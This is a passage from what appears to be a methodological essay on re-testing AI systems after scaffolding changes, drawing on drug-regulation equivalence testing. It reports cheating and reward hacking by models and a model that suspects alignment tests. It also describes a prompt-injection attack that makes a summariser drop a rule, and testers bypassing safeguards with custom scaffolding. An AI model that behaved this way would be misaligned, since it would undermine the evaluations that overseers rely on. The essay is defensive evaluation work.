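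None of these experiments counted unsafe actions. The safety entry is based on the assumption that wording that makes a model favour one of two identical tools could also make it favour the riskier of two different tools. The safeguard entry applies only if the developer wrote the new description. If an outside supplier wrote it, the change could be a rug-pull attack, and the developer should test for one.

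A single line in a system prompt can lower capability without the developer noticing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction added in April 2026 that told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. After users reported worse results, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line four days after release. A targeted retest should therefore include some tasks that the developer does not expect the change to affect.

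System prompts can have far larger effects on behaviour. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model, for leading Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that the problem began with an update to upstream code. An engineer could easily log such an update as a software change without checking whether it altered the prompt. The log should therefore contain the prompt exactly as the model receives it.

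Vaid, and separately Casey and colleagues, also found that single sentences changed how often models cheated or deceived, in ways that would have been hard to predict, so a new system prompt calls for a full safety re-evaluation. The evidence on safeguards is narrower. Gupta and colleagues found that safety reminders reduced unsafe tool calls after a refusal in chat, so a retest can focus on whether refusals still hold.

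### Compaction and lost rules

Compaction usually preserves a model's ability to finish a task, but some methods work badly with some models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied the compaction in OpenCode and kept the rest of the scaffolding fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

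Discarding the model's earlier reasoning before each summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on the same test from 0.59 to 0.43, but did not lower the other two models' scores. The researchers used only three papers and ran each one twice per setting, so these effect sizes are rough.

A summary may compromise safety by leaving out the rules. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked them to do what it prohibited. No model broke the rule while the full record was in view. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen deliberately used short summaries, and violations were rarer with longer ones.

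In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents working from a compacted context never exceeded their authority when the summary kept the constraints, but did so in 87% of cases when it omitted them. A retest can therefore begin by checking whether the summaries keep the constraints. On two programming tasks, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary dropped about one of the three rules against cheating, and that later summaries dropped more.

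Where the developer puts a rule also matters. In Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations of a rule in the system message, which the scaffolding preserved. When the same rule was a memory entry, violations rose by 45 percentage points. Moving a rule from the system message into memory to shorten the prompt therefore needs a retest, even if the wording stays the same.

Attackers can exploit this weakness by hiding text in a tool's output that tells the summariser to leave out a rule. One model resisted Chen's standard version of this attack but broke the rule 65% of the time under Chen's optimised version. Safeguard retests after compaction is added should include such an attack.

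### New tools

Browsing raises measured capability mainly by letting the model look up what it does not know. OpenAI measured this effect by retesting o3 with browsing on, and a developer can likewise rerun the tests that the model previously failed for lack of knowledge.

The effects on safety are wider. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five small models access to Wikipedia or the web. On one benchmark of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. Adding a safety prompt raised the last figure to only 77%. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell much less with the same web agent, from 96% to 89%.

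*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight open-weight models and found that even retrieved pages that warned against a harmful act raised harmful compliance, by an average of 25% over answers without retrieval. Harmfulness also varied with how the scaffolding connected the retrieval tool, even though the tool list stayed the same. Answers averaged 2.66 on a five-point scale of harmfulness when the model fetched the page and answered in one step, and 2.44 when it fetched the page first and received the harmful request afterwards.

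Yu and colleagues tested only small models. Nawal and colleagues took these measurements on models of up to 32 billion parameters, though they saw similar patterns in several leading closed models. The experiments show that browsing can weaken refusals, but the effects may differ in size in a current leading model. The safeguard entry has stronger support, because OpenAI had to write new prompt-injection tests for ChatGPT agent.

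The code runner entry is based on Yu and colleagues, who report that the decline in safety persisted, and often grew, in agents that could also run code and manage files. The other two entries are based on reasoning. A program with network access can download more tools, attack a server or send data out, and may do so without producing any text for an output filter to read. A developer could hardly list all the evaluation results that might change.

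### Budgets, sub-agents and filters

A larger token budget improves some models' results on some tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success rose with spending on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger budget. UK AISI, however, saw a gain of up to 59% from a tenfold budget increase. The developer should therefore retest the tasks on which unfinished runs were still making progress.

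The safety and safeguard entries for a larger budget are inferences. A longer run usually has more compactions, which create more chances to lose a rule. It also gives an attacker more attempts.

Splitting work among sub-agents has produced modest gains in capability, such as the two points Morph reported for a search sub-agent, and a retest can measure them. The effect on safety is much harder to predict. Gringras found that map-reduce caused large losses in safety in some models and none in others, and Vaid found that agents copied one another's cheating. Map-reduce also made Llama 4 refuse fewer unsafe requests, which justifies retesting safeguards. That retest should include harmful requests that look harmless when split into pieces, because a filter that reads one sub-question at a time may miss the harm in the full request.

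Removing an output filter invalidates the old safeguard test but not a capability estimate made without the filter. A safety score may have counted blocked answers as safe, so the developer needs to score the unfiltered answers.

### A working precedent

The evaluator Epoch AI already sorts its own changes in a similar way. The change log in its *SWE-bench Verified* lists each update with a version number, a description and usually a statement about its effect on scores.

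| Date (2026) | Version | Change | What Epoch AI did about old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 2.0.0 | Major upgrade of scaffolding, test environments and token limits | Re-evaluated key models; the default graph shows only results from this version on |
| 13 February | 2.0.1 | Newer version of the evaluation software | Kept them; expected no effect |
| 13 February | 2.0.2 | Claude Code and Codex added, a token-counting fault fixed for Google models, new tools for recent OpenAI models | Kept them; the changes did not apply to models already evaluated |
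| 6 March | 2.0.3 | Tidier rules for giving tools to recent OpenAI models | Kept them; expected no effect |

The February upgrade raised scores significantly, so reusing the old scores would have understated the older models' capabilities. Because Epoch AI changed three things at once, the new scores do not isolate the scaffolding's contribution.

The later entries are record-only changes, and version 2.0.2 is the best justified because others can check the reason given for it. Elsewhere on the same page, Epoch AI says it leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. It goes further than giving a reason and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points. It expects the real effect to be far smaller, since models had solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once. A developer could use the same kind of worst-case calculation to justify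 a record-only entry.

The log has no middle level and covers one capability benchmark. An update that leaves bug-fixing scores unchanged could still affect how often a model cheats.

### Rival approaches

Gringras argues for testing each configuration in which people will use a model. The best argument for this is that averages predict individual cases poorly. On the same sycophancy questions, the same scaffolding made one model much worse and another much better, and nobody could have predicted either change from the pooled result. Parts that work separately can also interfere with each other. When Gringras put a benchmark's strict system prompt into a scaffolding that lets a model call itself on parts of a long text, the prompt disabled those calls in all 10 cases tested with GPT-5.2.

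Gringras also rates the cost of checking that instructions reach every sub-agent as low, and the cost of testing a scaffolding that splits up tasks as medium. But the number of possible configurations grows very fast. If each of Gertler and colleagues' eight components had only three settings, there would be 6,561 configurations, and asking Gringras's 2,617 questions in each would require about 17 million answers for one model.

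Gringras asks for tests of only the combinations that developers intend to use, which is far more practical. Even so, someone has to decide whether a corrected typo creates a new configuration, and making that decision already means sorting changes by risk.

Another option is to test the model once with the strongest scaffolding that evaluators can build. If they reach the model's maximum capability, no later scaffolding can exceed it, so the developer can change the product freely without invalidating the result. This approach also accounts for attackers, who will not limit themselves to the official product. OpenAI takes this approach to capability claims and asks outside evaluators to use at least Codex when testing its models.

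Reaching the ceiling is difficult. OpenAI says custom scaffolding for every task and system would be ideal but is currently impractical. Strong set-ups also need careful checking. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, explain how a model's reach might grow after such a test. They assume that a model with fixed weights has some ultimate ceiling, but argue that better scaffolding can bring it closer. For example, a coding agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it in later rounds to find fixes that it could not check before. They object that developers schedule new assessments around training, so nobody examines scaffolding that changes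 in between. (OpenAI's 2025 framework was a partial exception.)

This argument is still a hypothesis. Researchers could settle it by keeping the model fixed, adding parts of the scaffolding one at a time and counting how many tasks the agent can solve within many attempts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose this experiment but did not run it.

A single test under strong elicitation also says little about tendencies, which have no maximum to aim for.

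Sorting by risk lets a developer save slow and expensive tests for the changes most likely to need them. It also leaves a written reason for each skipped test, which others can check when something goes wrong. But it depends on predictions, and Anthropic's experience with the length limit shows that a careful developer can predict wrongly. The best policy combines the three approaches. The developer measures capability once under the strongest elicitation it can manage, tests tendencies in the configuration it will ship, and sorts later changes to decide which of these tests to repeat.

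### Where the drug analogy strains

FDA can rank many tablet changes by size because a bigger change in an ingredient generally affects dissolution more. Scaffolding changes can't be ranked this way. One added sentence sharply increased cheating in Vaid's experiments, while Salle and colleagues more than doubled the compaction threshold without a measurable effect on two models. The five questions are therefore about how a change could affect the result, rather than how big the change is.

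A few quick tests might stand in for a full evaluation after a scaffolding change, as dissolution tests can stand in for human studies after a change to a tablet. Chen found that models broke a rule in 38% of episodes when the summary had dropped it and in none when the summary had kept it. Checking a summary for a rule is much quicker than running a long task to see whether the agent obeys it. Gringras's trace of which answer options reached the sub-agents is a similar check. Each test predicts the effect of only one kind of change, and most changes in the table have no such test yet.

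Another difference from drug regulation is that attackers can change the product to make it more dangerous, choosing whichever scaffolding serves them best. UK AISI's testers did this when they built their own scaffolding to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards. The developer should therefore set the levels for dangerous capabilities and safeguards by what an attacker could do with a change, even if ordinary users would hardly notice it. It should also apply the five questions to outside events. If someone publishes much better scaffolding for a model, the capability result may need renewing even though the developer has changed nothing.

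The effects of a scaffolding change differ by model, and drug regulation handles a similar problem by having FDA ask for more evidence when a drug dissolves poorly or has a narrow therapeutic range. FDA can look up those properties beforehand, but nobody has found a property of a model that predicts how it will respond to new scaffolding. A developer should therefore set a change's level separately for each model, and should not assume that a change that was harmless on one model will be harmless on another.

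This applies to every model in the configuration. In one of Chen's experiments, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer that changed only the model that writes the summaries could therefore make the agent much less safe.

The most serious objection to copying FDA's levels is that they exist largely to avoid unnecessary studies in people, whereas a developer can rerun an automated benchmark in hours. Anthropic now tests every system prompt change to Claude Code, including those that a risk-based scheme might have exempted from testing. Developers should therefore use the lowest level sparingly and run any relevant test that is quick and automatic, whatever level the table assigns to the change.

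Some evaluations still take a lot of skilled labor or computing time, however. Experts have to spend time attacking safeguards, and one of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used allows up to 10 hours on a high-end chip for each run. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests after a harmless change, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference, the chance that at least one will do so is 64%.

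## Testing whether an old result still holds

To find out whether an old result still holds, a developer compares the configuration that produced it with the one it now wants to release. The work has six steps:

1. Name the claim that the old result supports, for example that an assistant answers 90% of a set of risky requests safely.
2. Choose the tests that the change could affect, and add a few that it should leave alone.
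3. Fix the margin, the largest difference that will count as unimportant, before collecting any data.
4. Run the old and new configurations side by side on the same items, with the same model version and scoring.
5. Read transcripts, starting with the items on which the two configurations got different results.
6. Decide whether the old result stands.

Step 4 runs the old and new configurations together so that both are tested under the same conditions. Comparing new runs with the stored score would halve the cost, but the old configuration might score differently today for reasons unrelated to its scaffolding. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding errors can make a model answer differently on different hardware, or even in a different batch of requests. This happens even at a temperature of zero, the setting that should remove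 randomness. Scoring can vary too. When Gringras had an AI judge score 10,870 answers a second time, 1.7% of the labels changed.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose a developer gives 200 risky requests to the old configuration and 200 different ones to the new configuration. The old configuration answers 180 safely (90%) and the new one 170 (85%). The usual significance test gives a *p*-value of 0.13, so the developer reports no significant difference, although unsafe answers have risen from 20 to 30.

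Even equal scores would not rule out a large increase in unsafe answers. If both configurations answer safely 90% of the time, over 200 answers each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 3 percentage points. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, or about ±5 points, so the new configuration could be giving about 50% more unsafe answers than the old one.

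*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) suggests that this mistake persists because researchers often need to show that an effect is negligible, which the usual test cannot do. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", nearly always on the basis of a non-significant result.

AI developers make similar claims about compressed models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had a margin set in advance, and none came with the item-by-item results needed to check it. The claims may still be true, but the published evidence cannot establish them.

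### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. It starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter and tries to reject that assumption in each direction. Let *d* be the observed change in the share of safe answers (new minus old), *SE* its standard error and *m* the margin. The two configurations count as equivalent if both of these hold:

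(*d* + *m*) ÷ *SE* ≥ 1.645, which rules out a fall of *m* or more

(*d* − *m*) ÷ *SE* ≤ −1.645, which rules out a rise of *m* or more

This amounts to requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −*m* and +*m*. Regulators use the same rule for bioequivalence, with the same 5% limit on the chance of wrongly passing.

For many safety claims, the developer only needs to show that the new configuration is not worse, so it can use the first test alone, which is called a non-inferiority test. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes "non-inferior safety", which means showing that a treatment does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The agency uses a 95% interval, which cuts the chance of wrongly passing to 2.5%. AI developers could use this stricter interval when the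 possible harm is severe.

For a dangerous capability, the one-sided test has to rule out a rise instead of a fall. TOST is better when a change in either direction would be a problem. Refusal rates are an example, since a model that refuses more often may also be refusing harmless requests.

With a margin of 2 points, the results might look like this:

| 90% interval for the change in safe answers, in pp | Shown to be not worse? | Shown to be equivalent? | Decision |
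|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 to +0.8 | Yes | Yes | The old result stands |
| −1.4 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes | The old result stands, with a small loss on record |
| −0.5 to +3.5 | Yes | No | A claim of "at least this safe" stands |
| −3.5 to +1.0 | No | No | Undecided: run more items, or stop relying on the old result |
| −6.5 to −3.5 | No | No | The old result does not stand |

The second row is a real one, the pooled result for Gringras's critic pair.

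### How many items to run

If the two configurations answer different items, the number that each needs for TOST is

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ *m*²

Here *p* is the share of safe answers. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing to 5%, and the 1.282 gives the new configuration an 80% chance of passing (80% power) if there is no difference. An ordinary one-sided test would use 0.842 instead of 1.282. TOST needs the larger number because random error in either direction can cause a failure, so each of its two tests is allowed only half of the permitted 20%. With 90% safe answers and a 2-point margin, *n* is 0.18 × 8.57 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,900 items per configuration.

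Running both configurations on the same items is much cheaper, because items on which they agree add nothing to the difference. If *b* items went from safe to unsafe, *c* went from unsafe to safe and *n* is the number of items, then

*d* = (*c* − *b*) ÷ *n*, and *SE* ≈ √(*b* + *c*) ÷ *n*

For the paired design, the share of items with different results replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula for the number of items. If 6% differ, TOST needs 0.06 × 8.57 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,300 items. The unpaired design needs three times as many because two unrelated sets of answers that are each 90% safe would differ on 18% of items.

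| Margin | TOST, different items (per configuration) | TOST, same items | One-sided test, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | 15,400 | 5,100 | 3,700 |
| 2 pp | 3,900 | 1,300 | 930 |
| 5 pp | 620 | 210 | 150 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. These figures assume no true difference between the configurations. If the new configuration is really 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, only 1 point separates the true difference from the margin, so the one-sided test needs about 3,700 items instead of 930. With the European Medicines Agency's 95% interval, the equivalence test needs about 1,600 items instead of 1,300.

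The number of items a test needs has little to do with its difficulty. In the public results that Singh collected, compressing a model typically changed whether its answer was right on 4.8% of items in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on 14% in MMLU, which is easier. MMLU therefore needs about three times as many items. Singh's tables give 2,164 items for MMLU at a 2-point margin, but they use the value 0.842, which suits a one-sided test. TOST would have only 60% power with that many items and needs about 3,000 to reach 80%.

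A scaffolding change can alter far more answers than compression does. Map-reduce changed whether the answer was right on 31% of Gringras's factual control questions, and at that rate a TOST with a 2-point margin needs about 6,600 items. A developer should therefore start with a pilot of a few hundred items. It should also run the old configuration twice to learn how many results differ when nothing has changed.

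Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items whose results are unlikely to change, and they cut one benchmark almost in half this way. This saves money when the aim is to detect a decline, but a margin set for the full benchmark has to be adjusted. If half the items are dropped and all the changed ones stay, a 2-point difference becomes a 4-point difference, so the margin must double too. Items whose results never changed under one scaffolding may also change under the next.

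### Choosing the margin

The margin sets how much additional harm the developer will accept. Dividing 1 by the margin gives the number of requests per additional unsafe answer, which doctors call the number needed to harm. It is 50 for a margin of 2 percentage points and 200 for half a point. At the 2-point margin, an assistant that receives 5,000 risky requests a month could give 100 more unsafe answers. That might be tolerable if the answers are mildly biased, but not if they lead to unauthorised bank transfers.

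FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) offers a way to set an upper limit on the margin, although the guidance does not cover safety studies. The largest margin is the standard drug's entire benefit over a placebo, since a new drug that falls short by more than that may not work at all. FDA usually expects a smaller margin, which preserves an important part of the benefit. Likewise, if a safeguard cuts unsafe answers from 30% to 10%, a 20-point margin would accept a configuration in which the safeguard does nothing. A developer that wants to keep nine-tenths of the benefit would choose a 2-point margin.

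Cost pushes researchers toward wider margins. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of drug trials, notes earlier reports of wide margins and suggests that researchers may choose them to avoid very large trials. Lakens proposes that psychologists who have no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. For a safety claim, the amount of harm considered acceptable would then depend on the testing budget. A developer that cannot afford enough test items for the margin it needs should report the result as "undecided".

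The margin also cannot be chosen from the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its comparisons would have passed, but treats these figures only as limits on how large the effect could be. One was 0.427 standard deviations, which is too wide to count as evidence of no effect.

### When failures are rare

A margin in percentage points is a poor fit for rare failures. If an agent leaks private data in 0.1% of tasks, a 2-point margin would let the rate rise to 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

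Seeing no failures also doesn't show that the failure rate is negligible. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Two configurations could therefore both show no failures in 300 trials even if the old one fails once in 10,000 tasks and the new one once in 100. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

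When that is impractical, the developer can test with harder items or deliberate attacks, so that failures are common enough to compare. It can also count near misses, such as when the agent attempts a forbidden transfer that fails because of a typo. Both methods can show that the new configuration is worse, but neither measures the failure rate in ordinary use. A single severe failure in the new configuration deserves investigation, even though the difference between one failure and none is never statistically significant.

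### Checking that the test can detect a difference

The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial that can't detect differences makes two treatments appear more alike than they are. US regulations state that two drugs may look similar because both worked or because neither did.

Some AI tests have this weakness. In the trade-records test described earlier, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100 in the original scaffolding, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring software also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. Almost any scaffolding change would pass a retest on this benchmark.

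A developer can check that the test is sensitive enough by adding a positive control, a third configuration that should do worse. This could be the same system with the safety instructions removed from the system prompt. If the test does not detect the worse performance, a pass by the new configuration is not evidence that the old result still holds.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) combines positive controls, null controls (in which no difference should appear), and an equivalence margin fixed in advance. On two small models, the method detected a quality loss when the models' numbers were stored in 3 bits. With 4 bits, it found no difference at a resolution of 0.3 rating points.

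### One model and one test at a time

An average over several models does not establish that a result still holds for any one of them, as GPT-5.2's loss with Gringras's critic pair showed. Results from different tests should not be averaged either, because fewer biased answers do not make up for more unsafe tool calls. Each claim needs its own margin and has to pass its own test. Requiring every test to pass makes a good configuration more likely to fail, though it does not make an unsafe one more likely to pass. With five independent tests at 80% power, an unchanged configuration passes all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,000 paired items per test instead of 1,300.

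Even on a single test, the average score can hide changes that matter. Levothyrox patients made the same argument about average blood levels. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of models before and after compression. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the model had changed which items it got right. The developer should therefore look at every item that went from safe to unsafe, even if the average is unchanged, because one of them could be a request for help with a weapon.

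### Creeping decline

Small losses can add up if the developer compares each version only with the one before. Suppose every update lowers an assistant's share of safe answers by 0.5 percentage points, and the developer uses the one-sided test with a 2-point margin on 1,300 paired items, with the two versions differing on 6% of them. Each update has about a 70% chance of passing. After ten updates, the share of safe answers has fallen from 90% to 85%. If the developer instead compares every version with the original, the fifth update is 2.5 points down and has about a 1% chance of passing.

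Drug researchers call this problem biocreep. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine treatments, explains that it arises when one trial shows that drug B is not inferior to drug A, and another shows the same for drug C against drug B. Nobody has compared C with A, so C may lack much of A's benefit. The paper recommends basing the margin partly on the original trials against a placebo.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem in diagnostic software. They measured the share of sick patients that the software detects and the share of healthy patients that it clears, with a margin of 5 points for each. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. A policy of comparing each update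 with the last approved version let both measures fall significantly below their starting values.

Comparing each update only with the first version can also go wrong. In another simulation, the updates first improved the software and then alternated between making it worse and better. By then the software was so much better than the first version that the policy approved many of the bad updates. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline in both simulations by testing each update against every version approved so far.

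When scaffolding changes, the developer must compare the new configuration with the one originally evaluated, because the safety claim is based on that one. If a later version was clearly safer and users have come to rely on that, the developer should compare with that version too. This requires keeping the old prompts, tools and software working, and keeping access to the old model version. If the model is no longer available, the next best option is to rescore the stored transcripts with the current method.

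### How retests go wrong

Some faults affect mainly one configuration and create a false difference. Others affect both and can make them look falsely alike.

| Fault | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Broken answer parsing | More unreadable answers, a score of exactly zero, or a shift on the control questions | Read raw answers beside their scores, then rescore both configurations |
| Changed question format | The text that reached the model lacks answer options or instructions | Log every model call, restore the missing text and rerun |
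| Scaffolding not tuned to the model | Failed tool calls, or runs that stop to wait for a user | Repair the connection, or try scaffolding that suits the model |
| Too small a budget | Runs end at the limit, and scores are still rising with the budget | Raise the limit for both configurations |
| Reward hacking | Scores jump, and transcripts show shortcuts | Exclude the false successes and repair the task |
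| The model recognises the test | Its reasoning mentions being tested | Make the test more realistic, and give good behaviour less weight |

Parsing faults can change a score more than any real effect does. When Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text, the model's measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Smaller faults can reverse a conclusion. In Gringras's study, Gemini 3 Pro's share of unreadable multiple-choice answers rose from 1.0% to 3.4% with the tool loop. Gemini was 1.6 points less safe with the tool loop if those answers are counted as unsafe, but 0.6 points safer if they are left out. The developer should decide how to treat unreadable answers when it sets the margin.

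In Gringras, a configuration error also halved the output limit for each call in the scaffoldings, from the planned 2,048 tokens to 1,024. Of the 625 empty responses that Gringras excluded, 519 had reached the limit.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to correct for. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-5.5 had reason to believe that high scores might block its deployment or lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in a version without the threat. Its good behaviour may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do if it did not suspect a test. A scaffolding change can also affect how often a model suspects a test, for instance if a new system prompt makes the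 test environment look less like a real workplace. A developer who can read the model's reasoning should compare how often it mentions being tested in each configuration.

### A worked case: adding a browser

Suppose a company's assistant has no web access, and an earlier evaluation found that it answers about 90% of risky requests safely. The company now wants to add a browsing tool. This calls for a full safety re-evaluation, including two tests of whether the earlier finding still holds. One uses requests that the assistant can answer from memory, such as for an insulting joke. The other uses requests that invite a search, such as for ways to get around a particular shop's fraud checks.

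The company receives about 5,000 requests of each kind a month. Before running anything, it decides to accept at most 100 additional unsafe answers a month for either kind, which gives a margin of 2 points. It only needs to know that the assistant is not worse, but it plans enough items for TOST so that it has some to spare. In a pilot, 6% of results differed, so it runs both versions on 1,300 items per test. As a positive control, it also runs the old version without its safety instructions. That version scores 12 points lower on both tests, which shows that the tests can detect a decline.

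| | Answerable from memory | Inviting a search |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, old version | 1,170 (90.0%) | 1,157 (89.0%) |
| Safe before, unsafe now | 41 | 104 |
| Unsafe before, safe now | 37 | 39 |
| Safe answers, new version | 1,166 (89.7%) | 1,092 (84.0%) |
| Change, in pp | −0.3 | −5.0 |
| 90% interval, in pp | −1.4 to +0.8 | −6.5 to −3.5 |

The new version passes the first test and fails the second. The company then reads the transcripts of every item that changed. In nine of the 104 newly unsafe answers, the assistant had refused and quoted a warning from a web page, and the AI judge had misclassified the quotation as advice. The company corrects the judge's instructions and rescores every answer from both versions, which changes only those nine labels. The loss on the second test shrinks to 4.3 points (interval −5.8 to −2.9), so the new version still fails.

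In most of the other 95 answers, the assistant found a page with the harmful information and summarised it, although the old version had refused the same request. This is a real change in behaviour, and the company can see where in the process it happens.

Averaging these two tests with four others of the same size on which the versions tied would have hidden the loss, because the overall loss would have been 0.8 points, well within the company's margin.

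The company decides that the old result still holds for requests the assistant answers from memory, but not for those likely to prompt a search. It keeps browsing off and adds a step that checks each request before the assistant can search. Because this step is another scaffolding change, the company must repeat both tests, again comparing the results with the original version's. It needs fresh items for the second test, since it designed the fix after reading the failures on the old ones. It also adds a test with harmless requests to see whether the new check blocks them.

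Even if the revised version passes, the company cannot release it yet. The company has no earlier result on prompt injection to compare with, so it has to set an absolute limit on how often such attacks may succeed and run a new test to check whether the revised version stays within that limit.

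## Covering later scaffolding changes in advance

A developer that handles each scaffolding change separately must design new tests each time and often has to decide what counts as a pass while a release is waiting. It can avoid some of this by planning for later changes during the original evaluation. Drug and device regulators let companies do this by testing a range of settings at the start, or by agreeing on the tests and pass marks for a change before making it.

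### Testing a range of settings

EMA's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) calls a tested range a design space, meaning the combinations of material properties and process settings that a company has shown to give a good product. The company proposes the design space and the regulator approves it. After that, adjusting the properties or settings counts as a change only if it goes outside the design space, and it then normally requires a regulatory submission.

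The company has to test settings in combination. If it varies one setting while holding the others constant, it learns only that setting's acceptable range, and several such ranges together do not make a design space. In one of EMA's examples, a tablet must release more than 80% of its drug, and two settings affect the release. When the first setting is 46, the second can range from 0 to 1.5. When the second is 0.8, the first can range from 43 to 54. The company may use the exact, curved boundary or choose a smaller region that is easier to follow, with the first setting between 44 and 53 and the second between 0 and 1.1.

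Scaffolding settings can interact too. Suppose a developer evaluated an agent with a budget of 10 million tokens and no email tool. It wants to be free to raise the budget to 100 million tokens and to add email, as long as the agent breaks its rules in no more than 5% of tasks. Invented results might look like this:

| Tasks with a broken rule | No email tool | Email tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 2% | 3% |
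| 100 million tokens | 3% | 9% |

A developer that changed one setting at a time would test three of these four configurations, and all three would pass. The fourth might fail because long runs need context compaction, which can drop a ban on emailing outsiders, and losing that ban matters only if the agent can send email.

The developer should therefore test the corners of the range, where each setting is at its lowest or highest value. Three settings give eight corners and ten give 1,024, so the range can include only the few settings most likely to change. With 930 items per corner, as in the earlier one-sided test with a 2-point margin, eight corners take 7,440 runs. The developer should also test some points inside the range, because the worst result may lie between the extremes. For a dangerous capability, testing only the corner with the most tools and the largest budget could miss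 the worst result, since Vercel's agent did better after losing 13 of its 15 tools.

This method suits token budgets, retry limits, numbers of sub-agents and tools that are either on or off, but not system prompts, because their wordings don't fall on a scale with two ends to test. EMA wants companies to point out any settings they never varied during development. A developer should do the same for its prompt, since tests of a range don't cover settings that stayed fixed.

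The developer also has to choose the right unit for each limit. If stirring can damage a product, EMA suggests that the company specify the shear rate (a measure of the strain on the liquid) instead of the stirring speed, because the same speed has different effects in a larger vessel. For an agent that tends to lose rules during compaction, the number of compactions may be a better limit than the number of tokens, because a model with a larger context window can process more tokens before compacting.

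### Agreeing on the tests before the change

The ICH Q12 guideline, which also introduced established conditions, lets a drug company get approval for a plan, called a post-approval change management protocol, before it makes a change. The company describes the change, its risks, the studies it will run and the results that will count as a pass. The regulator reviews this protocol and agrees how the company will report the change, usually by a quicker route than normal. The company then runs the studies and, if the results pass, reports them by the agreed route, which may require the regulator's approval before the change takes effect. If the results fail, the ordinary rules apply.

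An approved protocol can go out of date, so the company must check its risk assessment against any new information before making the change. If the risk has risen, it can no longer use the quicker route. The company can replace a test with one that is at least as good at detecting the change's effects, normally just by notifying the regulator. It can also make small unforeseen adjustments if it can justify them, but significant ones, such as reordering the manufacturing steps, need a separate submission.

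A change does not qualify for a protocol if it needs new safety or efficacy data, or studies of how the body handles the drug. ICH's examples include changes that require tests of immune reactions. This rule would exclude a change like the new stabiliser in Eprex, but only if someone recognised that such tests were needed.

For scaffolding, the equivalent is to write plans only for changes that need a targeted retest. A change often needs a full re-evaluation because the developer cannot predict which results it might affect, and so cannot specify the right tests in advance. AI developers also have no regulator to approve the plan. The nearest substitute would be for someone outside the product team to approve a dated copy before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust the pass marks to fit the results.

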